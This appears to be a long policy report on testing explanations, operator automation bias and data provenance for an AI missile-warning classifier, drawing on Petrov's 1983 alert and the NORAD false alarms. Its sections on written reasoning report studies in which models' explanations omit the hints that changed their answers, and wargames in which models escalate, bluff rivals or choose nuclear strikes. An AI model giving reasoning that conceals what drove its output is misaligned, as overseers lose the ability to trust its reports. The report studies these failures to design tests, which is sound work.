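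*Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the American national laboratories, describes a network that classified spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. Experts expected a sound model to rely on vertical stripes, and the saliency maps of a model pretrained on everyday photographs sometimes highlighted those stripes. But the model was predicting "curtains", which have vertical folds, so its maps may have been faithful. The experts' approval showed only that the model was using the expected part of the image. A reviewer who sees Curlew's map highlight a plume therefore also needs to know what Curlew classified the plume as.

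### Similar cases and stated confidence

A system can also display the training examples whose internal representations in the network are closest to that of a new hot spot. This can reveal that nothing in the training data looked much like the new event, or that all the close matches came from the simulator. The similarity does not prove that those examples produced the score. To test that, a developer can remove the 50 displayed examples, retrain the model and compare the result with what happens after removing 50 examples at random. If the score stays at 0.94 both times, the test has found no sign that the displayed examples influenced it more than random ones. Some models avoid the problem by classifying new inputs through comparison with stored examples, so the displayed cases are part of the computation.

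Stated confidence, such as Curlew's 0.94, does not explain the output, but it is the easiest of these outputs to check. A score of 0.94 for a launch is calibrated if about 94% of the events that receive about that score are launches. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

Methods with equally good calibration figures can differ greatly in other respects. Anderson and colleagues compared three methods on a language model that sorts scientific abstracts by discipline. All three had a calibration error of about 0.13 and were right 67% to 69% of the time. But the set of disciplines the software treated as credible included the right one 70% of the time with one method and 83% with another. The method that reached 83% took 217 minutes to produce its estimates, compared with a minute and a half for the fastest, so it would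 be too slow to use in a warning centre.

Calibration also depends on how common launches are in the test data. Suppose Curlew's scores are calibrated on a test set in which one event in four is a launch. A score of 0.94 means odds of 0.94 to 0.06, or about 15.7 to 1. Before anyone saw the images, the odds were 1 to 3, so the images multiplied them by 47. If only one hot spot in 10,000 is a launch in service, the same evidence multiplies odds of 1 to 9,999 by 47, which gives a probability of about 0.5%. Almost all of the same classifier's "high confidence" warnings would then be false. An owner who reports a confidence score should therefore state the mix of events in the test data.

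### A language model's written reasons

Language models can write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. "Reasoning models" have had extra training to do this at length. The text is another output of the same network, so it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like one.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) later tested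 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so even at the top of the range about one in ten of these hints went unmentioned. The two studies used different models, so the higher figures do not establish a trend.

Whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me*, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is a problem for the briefing tool that condenses intelligence reports, because a planted falsehood would look like helpful information, which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning almost never acknowledged.

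Researchers can also test explanations without a hint by asking a question and its opposite, for example whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. If a model's reasoning supports "yes" both times, at least one of the arguments did not determine the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such contradictions on ordinary benchmarks and found that reasoning models do better than others but are still not entirely faithful. Another test is to edit the reasoning itself. In earlier experiments recounted by *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), researchers cut the text short or inserted errors, and models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the answer did not depend entirely on the text.

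Parcalabescu and Frank, whom the same paper cites, object that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. They are right, but this limitation matters less to a certifier than to a scientist. If the stated reasoning omits a planted sentence that reversed the answer, the explanation has failed, whatever happened inside the model. The objection does mean that a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

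### Stated reasons in simulated crises

Several teams have had language models run fictional countries or recommend nuclear policy, and have recorded the models' stated reasons along with their choices. These studies are relevant to any tool that gives a commander a recommendation and a reason for it, though they are poor forecasts of what governments will do. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that no leader is likely to hand over the most important decision of their life to an AI.

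*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each turn, the model wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict, and some of the reasons they gave involved deterrence or the advantage of striking first. The researchers put the reasoning first partly so that it would shape the action, but the order alone doesn't show that it did.

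*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) provides some evidence that a model's stated reasons can omit something that strongly affects its behavior. The study reran the peaceful starting scenario with one small model, ten times per setting. Telling the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57%, though the instruction itself could have caused the drop without the thoughts that followed. Lowering the temperature, a setting for how random the output is, cut the score by 48%, even though a fictional country's account of its strategy would not be expected to mention that setting.

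The language a model reasons in can matter as much as the content of its reasoning. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. One scenario, in which the country was already winning, was run 30 times in each of two languages with the same English prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 93% of runs when told to write all its analysis in English and 37% when told to write it in Japanese. Without any instruction about analysis, the English rate was 40%. Requiring written analysis in English therefore more than doubled the launch rate, which shows that requiring an explanation can change the decision being explained. Testers should therefore examine a system with its explanations switched on, as it will run in service.

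Touchent also compared the wording of the model's reasoning with its decisions. In the English runs without the extra instruction, the model launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 whose reasoning did not. The association is strong, but Touchent cautions that it doesn't establish cause, since the model generates the reasoning and the decision together.

The most detailed record is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, publicly signalled its intentions to the rival, and chose an action that could differ from the signal. It also wrote a private rationale.

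Signals matched actions about 70% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time for Gemini. Claude's signals matched 84% of its low-level actions, while 70% of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced. The signals were addressed to a rival in a game that allowed bluffing, so these figures do not measure how honest a model's explanations are, and a model that bluffs an opponent may still give its user an accurate account.

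The private reasoning is more relevant, but the evidence is mixed. Payne points out that each phase received the text of the earlier ones, and that the limit Claude described, threatening all-out nuclear war without starting it, matched its actions. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 described its worsening position and still chose restraint, whereas under a deadline its actions closely matched its reasons. All of this evidence is correlational. A direct test would alter the assessment, rerun the turn and check whether the action changed.

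To check explanations, a reviewer needs a log that records what the software chose separately from what happened afterwards. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a limited nuclear campaign and described the strike as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A rule that simulated accidents then raised the campaign to the maximum, and the game recorded all-out nuclear war. Anyone who compared the stated reason with the final result would wrongly conclude that the explanation was false.

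The design also limits what the games show about crises. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Press coverage exaggerated the results. AI Frontiers repeats the claim that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". Payne's figure is alarming, but it is the share of games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, not a rate per decision.

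In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a question is repeated. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and asked for a short rationale with each answer. Each model received every question five times, with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both a nuclear threat or strike and a non-nuclear option.

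A commander could therefore receive a well-argued case for a nuclear threat and, on asking again, an equally well-argued case against one. Neither argument would explain why the software produced that answer on that run, because the facts were the same both times. The benchmark has no correct answers or human baseline, and experts might also change their answers when asked again. But showing how often repeated runs agree would take little effort and be more informative than a second paragraph of reasons.

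Some rationales make claims that a tester could check. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues reviewed by hand, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A tester could add a sentence to the scenario saying that China has abandoned the policy. If the recommendation never changes, the policy probably had no effect on it.

### Looking inside the network

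Researchers can also look for patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to something meaningful, then change a pattern and watch the output. In Curlew, engineers might find a pattern that tracks the angle of the sun. If the launch score falls when they set the pattern to its value for a different angle, the network was using that information. If the score doesn't change, the pattern was only correlated with the sun's angle.

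Tracing a model's internal computation can expose a false explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

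The same researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also requires access to the model's weights, which a military customer may not have unless the contract provides it. For now, inspection is better suited to investigating a particular suspicion, such as whether Curlew relies on a quirk of the simulator, than to explaining every alert.

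### Readable models or tested performance

Some researchers would avoid opaque models altogether, because any explanation of one can fail. The best-known argument for this is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, or it could replace the model. Users cannot tell which cases those are. She also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate, at least where the inputs are well structured and meaningful.

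The opposing view is that trust in a system should depend on how well it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, because patients got better. If a readable classifier misses 4 launches in 100 and a neural network misses 1, with equal false alarm rates, choosing the readable one means missing 3 more launches in every 100.

How far test results can be trusted depends on whether the tests resemble the conditions of use. Millions of patients have taken aspirin, and a model that predicts worn missile parts can be compared with thousands of real inspections, but there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack to test against. Kapusta and colleagues write that testers cannot try every condition on a neural network and that tiny changes to an input can produce wild changes in output. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeated tuning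 for one test setting can even make a model worse in environments that its training data covered. The network's advantage of three launches in a hundred could come from having learned patterns specific to the simulator.

The readable model took its thresholds from the same simulator, but a physicist can judge whether a threshold of 10 degrees makes sense before any attack and without any test data. This second check is the best reason to prefer readable models where real cases are scarce. The case for them is much weaker with raw images, because a readable rule needs features such as movement, which still have to be extracted from the pixels.

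For a system like Curlew, it would be sensible to use a neural network to process images and a readable rule to combine its score with radar and other evidence. The final step has few inputs, each with a plain meaning, so an opaque model would add little there. A programme that still proposes one should also build a readable model and show the certifier how the two differ in accuracy on the same unseen data. The image network still needs evidence of performance, an independent sensor to catch its errors, and explanations that testers have tried and failed to disprove.

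### A requirement that a system can fail

"The system shall be explainable" is a poor requirement because any display of reasons would meet it. Hays's proposal for "transparent logic paths" has the same weakness unless someone specifies how to test the paths. A usable rule needs a test, a pass mark, a tester from outside the programme and a consequence for failing.

The wording below is illustrative, and the numbers are open to argument. With 300 cases and a pass mark of 285, explanations that are right 98% of the time would almost certainly pass. Explanations that are right 89.9% of the time, the best rate in *Lie to Me*, would have less than a 1% chance of passing. Passing would show that the explanations usually identify what influenced the output, but not that the output is correct or that a tired officer could use the explanation.

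1. For every output, the owner of a critical system shall identify the input, or the passage in a source document, that influenced the output most.
2. Before each new version enters service, a testing office outside the programme shall choose 300 cases that the developer has not seen, and shall run the system as operators will use it, with explanations switched on.
3. For a classifier, the office shall replace the input that the explanation ranks first with a plausible alternative, and then do the same for another input chosen at random. The explanation passes a case if the first replacement changes the output more than the second.
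4. For a language model, the office shall plant misleading sentences in source documents until it has 300 cases in which a planted sentence changed the output. The explanation passes a case if it identifies that sentence as an influence.
5. If the explanation passes fewer than 285 of the 300 cases, the owner shall remove it from operators' screens and from the assurance case. The owner shall not put the version into service until a corrected explanation passes on new cases, or until the testing office has confirmed that an independent check would expose the system's errors before anyone acted on them.

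## Checking that explanations help people judge a warning

An explanation can pass all 300 of those cases and still not help the watch officer who has to use it. It might take her four minutes to read, or make a false alert so convincing that she stops looking for another cause. Testers therefore have to give the explanation to the people who will use it, allow them only the time they would have during a real warning, and count their mistakes.

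### What Petrov knew in 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite early-warning system. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. A siren sounded, and a red screen displayed "launch". In an interview thirty years later, reported in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more missiles, and the screens changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

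Petrov had orders to base his decision on the computer's readings. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second of delay left the leadership less time. Accounts differ on how much depended on him. The BBC writes that he chose not to report the attack, while Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on a Washington Post interview, says that an alert had already gone to the general staff automatically. He judged the alarm false in less than five minutes and told army headquarters that the system was malfunctioning. He put the odds at 50-50, and knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

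Some of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert were better than others. He expected a real American attack to be a barrage, Physics Today reports, and five missiles were too few to cripple the country. He also knew that the satellite system had flaws. The alert had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, which made him suspicious because it seemed too clear. Radar operators had also seen no missiles. Petrov trusted the radar more than the satellites, but it could detect missiles only well after a launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). The radar would probably have shown nothing in the first few minutes of a real attack, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence.

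A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches. According to RFE/RL, a program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed. TIME reports that Petrov and his colleagues found the cause only after a six-month investigation.

An explanation could have given Petrov firmer grounds for doubt. It could have shown that all five reports came from the same satellite, so a single fault might explain them all. It could have shown where the sun was relative to the satellite's line of sight, which engineers can calculate from the orbit and the time without relying on the filter that failed. It could also have shown how soon the radar could detect a missile launched at that moment.

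A list of the 28 or 29 checks that the alert had passed might have accurately explained why Oko raised the alarm, but it could have made matters worse, because it would have given most officers strong reason to confirm an attack. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were trained to obey orders, would have passed the alarm on, so his own good judgement is poor evidence of how a whole crew would perform.

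Operators can also err by rejecting a system's output when it is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. A test of operators has to count both correct outputs they reject and incorrect ones they accept.

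### How often people accept a wrong answer

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a 2022 survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most.

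One study concludes that a little knowledge of AI makes people more likely to over-rely on it than no knowledge or a lot. But its figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure willingness to follow advice rather than error. Few participants were at the expert end of the scale, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to answer the question, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the civilians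 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and AI background. Training may explain the gap, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, so one would expect about 524 trials with advice. The study counts 516, which suggests that it includes trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Because it counts advice as followed only if the cadet switched answers, a cadet who was right from the start and stayed right would appear to have rejected correct advice. Testers can avoid this problem by scoring the final decision to confirm or reject the alert instead of changes of mind.

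Experienced professionals make such errors in their own field too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. The AI made their estimates more accurate on average. But on the study's clinically important decision, whether the percentage was above or below 25, experts abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong AI output in 38 of 560 cases (7%) and corrected a wrong one after seeing correct output in only 29.

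Half of the images had a 10-second time limit. A wrong output overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the limit, in 19 of 280 cases each, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. The display also included explanations, such as similar example images and markings on the cells the software had detected. Since every AI-assisted case came with explanations, it is impossible to tell from the study whether they prevented errors or contributed to them.

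### Better decisions or only more agreement

Researchers separate these effects by giving one group the AI's answer with an explanation and another group the answer alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reports this comparison for three tasks, with about 100 online workers per condition. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, with help from software that was right 84% of the time. People were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the software's answer and its stated confidence, and 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind its answer. The difference between the last two figures is small enough to be chance.

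The similar averages hid two opposite effects. For beer reviews and law-school admission questions, explaining the software's preferred answer made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers also tried highlighting the case for the second most likely answer when the software's confidence was low. This made people agree less often with its uncertain answers but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. It would not have helped Petrov, because Oko gave its false alarm the highest rating.

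Newer experiments with explanations in ordinary language have found much the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people accepted 74.6% of correct advice with explanations, up from 69.9% without them. Explanations did not clearly change how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0% of the time without them and 37.7% with them. Overall performance improved slightly, but the paper cautions that this does not show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

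*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy. People relied more on the AI's predictions when they had an explanation, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones.

Collecting the human's judgement before showing the machine's may work better. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a method that combines independent human and AI judgements and uses a tiebreak where they differ. It was more accurate than AI advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, which drew on 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. It did worse at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people on their own were right only 51.1% of the time, barely above chance. For Curlew, one officer would assess the raw images without seeing the score, which is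 worthwhile only if officers can tell a plume from sunlight unaided.

### How far the results apply to trained crews

None of these experiments tested serving missile-warning crews, and there is reason to expect them to do better than the general public. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. The studies that did find bias in such experts had much weaker evidence of it, and several of the remaining studies had paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake.

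Other differences suggest that crews could do worse. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave participants good reason to check it. A warning system classifies almost every hot spot correctly. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Crews also have no real nuclear attacks to learn from. However, they have minutes to decide, while the participants had seconds.

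The percentages from these studies are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a warning centre. The finding that explanations can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers is more likely to apply there, because it has appeared in several tasks and with several kinds of explanation. Anyone who claims that a nuclear crew is an exception should have to show it by testing the crew.

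### What a second alarm is worth

An officer can read an explanation correctly and still misjudge how likely an attack is. Suppose Curlew's warning centre sees 1,000 ambiguous events a year, and the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 10,000. Curlew raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the ambiguous events, or one a year, and detects 99% of real attacks.

Over 10,000 such years, the centre would receive about 10,000 false alarms and one true one. The chance that any given alarm is true is therefore about 1 in 10,000.

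Suppose that radar software with the same error rates also reports an attack. If its errors are independent of Curlew's, it will repeat only 1 in 1,000 of Curlew's false alarms, which leaves 10 in 10,000 years. It will confirm 99% of the attacks that Curlew detects, so the expected number of confirmed attacks is 0.98. An alarm from both systems then has about a 9% chance of being real (0.98 / (0.98 + 10)). If the radar software makes exactly the same errors as Curlew, all 10,000 false alarms remain, and its agreement adds almost no evidence that an attack is real.

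| What the officer has | Chance of attack in a normal year (1 in 10,000 beforehand) | Chance of attack in a crisis year (1 in 100 beforehand) |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm from Curlew alone | 0.01% | 1% |
| Radar agrees and shares all of Curlew's errors | 0.01% | 1% |
| Radar agrees and repeats one in ten of Curlew's errors | 0.1% | 9% |
| Radar agrees and its errors are independent | 9% | 91% |

In a crisis year, the same two alarms could mean a 1% or a 91% chance of attack, depending only on whether the systems share their errors. The display must therefore show the officer whether the systems are independent.

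Software that reduces each system's false alarms can still make a joint alarm less likely to be real. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. Suppose such software cuts each system's false alarms to a tenth, but both systems run it and now make the same errors. In a normal year, the chance that a joint alarm is real would fall from 9% to 0.1%, because joint false alarms would be a hundred times more common.

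In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) proposes using several algorithms trained on different data sets. This helps only if the data sets do not share a flaw, such as one introduced by a common simulator.

Listing the sources separately may not help either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice less often when the AI's advice was split by source. A useful line on Curlew's display would read "Radar agrees, but its software was trained on the same simulator". If nobody has checked for shared errors, the display should show this, and the officer should not treat the agreement as confirmation.

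### A test for the crews

In an illustrative test, each of Curlew's 60 watch officers judges 20 alerts on a training system with no connection to the live network. Ten alerts come with explanations and ten without, and Curlew's output is correct for half of each set. Testers spread the 20 alerts over several weeks of simulator training, among many routine hot spots that Curlew classifies correctly, because officers who expect every second alert to be wrong will be more suspicious than on a normal shift.

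- The wrong outputs include sunlight on cloud, a faulty sensor, a flaw that misleads both Curlew and the radar software, and real launches that Curlew labels as something else. The explanations are the ones that the system actually produces for these cases, without any tidying by the developer.
- Officers have as long as they would have on duty in half of the cases, and half as long in the rest. An answer that comes too late counts as a failure. Some sessions take place at the end of a night shift.
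- Testers report how often officers accept a wrong output and how often they reject a correct one, as separate figures, with and without explanations.
- In some pairs of cases the evidence is identical, but the display describes the radar as independent in one and as sharing Curlew's errors in the other. If officers are equally willing to confirm an attack both times, the wording has failed.

Invented results show why the two error rates have to be separate.

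| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 60 of 300 (20%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 90 of 300 (30%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 450 of 600 (75%) | 465 of 600 (77.5%) |

A developer could truthfully report that explanations improved accuracy in this test, where half of the outputs were correct. In service, almost every missile alarm would be false. If officers accepted false alarms as often as they accepted wrong outputs in the test, they would judge about 80% of alarms correctly without the explanations and 70% with them. The explanations would also make officers less likely to dismiss a real attack, so a certifier needs separate limits, set before the test, on how often officers accept false alarms and how often they dismiss real ones. Political leaders and commanders should decide how to weigh a false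 alarm against a missed attack, and the developer should not settle this by choosing the mix of test cases.

A test with sixty officers can reveal only large effects. With 300 cases in each condition, a rise in wrong acceptances from 10% to 15% could still be due to chance, and the result is even less certain because answers from the same officer tend to be similar. The testing office should repeat the test with later versions and combine the results only if the explanations have not changed.

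### The time an explanation takes

A common objection to explanations is that they take time nobody has. An intercontinental attack may leave 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a watch officer would get only a small part of that. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that persuasive explanations made response times longer and more variable without improving accuracy. Shanahan warns that a real crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation.

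This is a good argument against asking an officer to read a page of reasons during an alert. It is weaker against a short display, because engineers can work out much of what matters in advance. They can find out whether two systems share errors before either goes into service, and they can calculate, without the classifier, the sun's angle and the earliest time radar could detect a missile. An officer could read "one satellite, sun near line of sight, too early for radar detection" in a few seconds.

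Crews can also learn a system's weaknesses in training, before they face a real warning. *AI In The Line Of Fire* recommends exercises in which commanders practise challenging AI output. An officer who has seen Curlew mistake sunlight for a launch twenty times in a simulator needs only a reminder that it can make this error.

Leaving out the explanation does not guarantee a more careful decision, either. The experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues gave more weight to the AI's estimate under the 10-second limit. A score of 0.94 with no explanation is no safer than Oko's rating of "highest", because an officer in a hurry may accept it without question.

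The test can measure delay as well as errors. Average times are not enough, because an explanation that adds 10 seconds for most officers might add three minutes for one in twenty, and one of those slower officers could be on duty when an alert arrives. If an explanation makes the slowest officers miss the deadline, or takes time without reducing errors, the owner should remove it from the alert screen and keep it for those who investigate the alert afterwards.

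## Recording where data and models came from

On 9 November 1979, a test appeared as a massive Soviet missile attack on screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles) and the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reconstructs the episode from declassified documents.

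Investigators spent four months trying to find out how the test data had reached the live screens, and failed. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, wrote to the head of the air force that the investigators' tests could not replicate the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. If NORAD's computers had logged every step in the data's path, the investigators could probably have looked up the answer.

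Press reports blamed a staff member for loading a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because software simulating an attack to test NORAD's new computers had somehow sent its output to the live display. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that NORAD got a separate $16 million test centre after the alert.

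### The false alerts of 1980

Test data was taken as real twice more before the test centre opened, both times while a general was monitoring the test. On 5 March 1980, the computer of a new radar treated a simulated target as real. The next day, a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as live data because a switch was in the wrong position, although everyone involved had known about the test for 72 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two memos from 7 March about this second error, one blaming the operator in Australia and the other blaming staff at Buckley, an American base, for giving the wrong order. Neither error led to any military reaction.

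A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false missile alerts of June 1980. To check that its lines to command posts worked, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June the chip, which was in the multiplexer, the device that put warning data into message form, began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. Strategic Air Command's screens showed 2 missiles, then 200, and later 2,020, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter. Engineers installed software to stop further false messages, but it did not work when the fault recurred on 6 June.

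Duty officers realised within minutes that the warnings were false. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, gives three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Curlew's mistakes would give officers fewer clues. Every command post would receive the same score of 0.94, and because the classifier is trained to recognise launches, the events it mistakes for launches will tend to resemble them.

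NORAD's fixes included software that compared each outgoing message with its source data, a screen that showed what NORAD was sending, and a new format for the line checks. NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the message and the receiver recalculates it. A simpler version would add up the digits. If NORAD sends 000 with a check number of 0 and the faulty chip changes the message to 200, the receiver gets a sum of 2 and rejects the message. This works only if NORAD calculates the check number before the message reaches the chip. If NORAD calculates it afterwards, the check number will also be 2 and the receiver will accept the false message.

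The records and checks in this table are inferences from the accounts of each failure.

| Date | What failed | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data reached the live display by an unknown route | A mark of origin on all data, which the display checks, and a log of every transfer |
| 5 March 1980 | A radar computer treated a simulated target as real | A "simulated" mark that carries over to anything calculated from simulated data |
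| 6 March 1980 | A switch let test data out as live | A mark of origin added before the data reach the switch, and a log of the switch's position |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A chip changed the numbers in outgoing messages | A check number calculated before the chip, and a screen showing outgoing messages |

Marking live data is safer than marking test data. A display that rejects only data marked "test" will treat test data as real if they lose their mark. Test data cannot pass as live if each sensor marks its live data with a code that the simulator cannot produce. However, a fault in this marking could hide a real attack, so the display should show unmarked data as "origin unverified" instead of deleting them.

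### Five steps from sensor to alert

A trained classifier needs a longer record than a message does, because its behaviour depends on data that engineers may have collected years earlier. Making this record for Curlew would take five steps.

1. Identify every source. The contractor lists each satellite, archive, simulator and labelling firm that supplied data, with dates. "Air force archive" is too vague, because one archive can hold both live recordings and exercises.
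2. Record every transformation. The entry names the script, its version and the person who ran it, and gives the number of sequences in each category before and after. A total alone would not reveal that a filter had removed mostly sunlight.
3. Fix the versions. The contractor gives every file a code that changes if the file does, and signs it.
4. Link the data to the model and the model to its outputs. The training record identifies the exact data, code and settings. The log of each alert identifies the model version, the images it received and the alert threshold. An investigator can then run version 7 on the same images and see whether the score is still 0.94.
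5. Keep the record up to date in service. If engineers recalibrate a satellite's sensor, Curlew's scores may change even though the model has not.

NORAD did not keep this last kind of record before June 1980. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that faults in computers or communications equipment might produce false information two or three times a year, but nobody had recorded the incidents.

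The link between the data and the model is the hardest to verify. An outside team could retrain version 7 from the recorded data, but the result might not match exactly because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The team would have to compare how the two models behave. Alternatively, an inspector could watch the original training run and sign its log.

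### What hashes and signatures prove

The code in the third step is a cryptographic hash, calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file, whether it holds one image or all 60,000 sequences, into a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. A certifier can check whether anyone has altered the training data by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the one in the record. A cyclic redundancy check is no substitute because, although it catches random faults, a saboteur can easily change a file without changing its check number.

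Someone who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature guards against this. The labelling firm keeps a private key secret and publishes a public key. It uses the private key to turn the file's hash into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that file.

The log also needs protection from tampering. If each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next one. A person who controls the whole log could still rewrite every later entry, so the contractor should regularly send the latest hash to an office outside the programme.

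Hashes and signatures do not prove that the data are true. If an analyst labels a flash of sunlight "ballistic missile launch" and the firm signs the file, the hash will match and the signature will be valid even though the label is wrong. A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed this exact file, not that the firm handed over all its recordings or that nobody stole the key.

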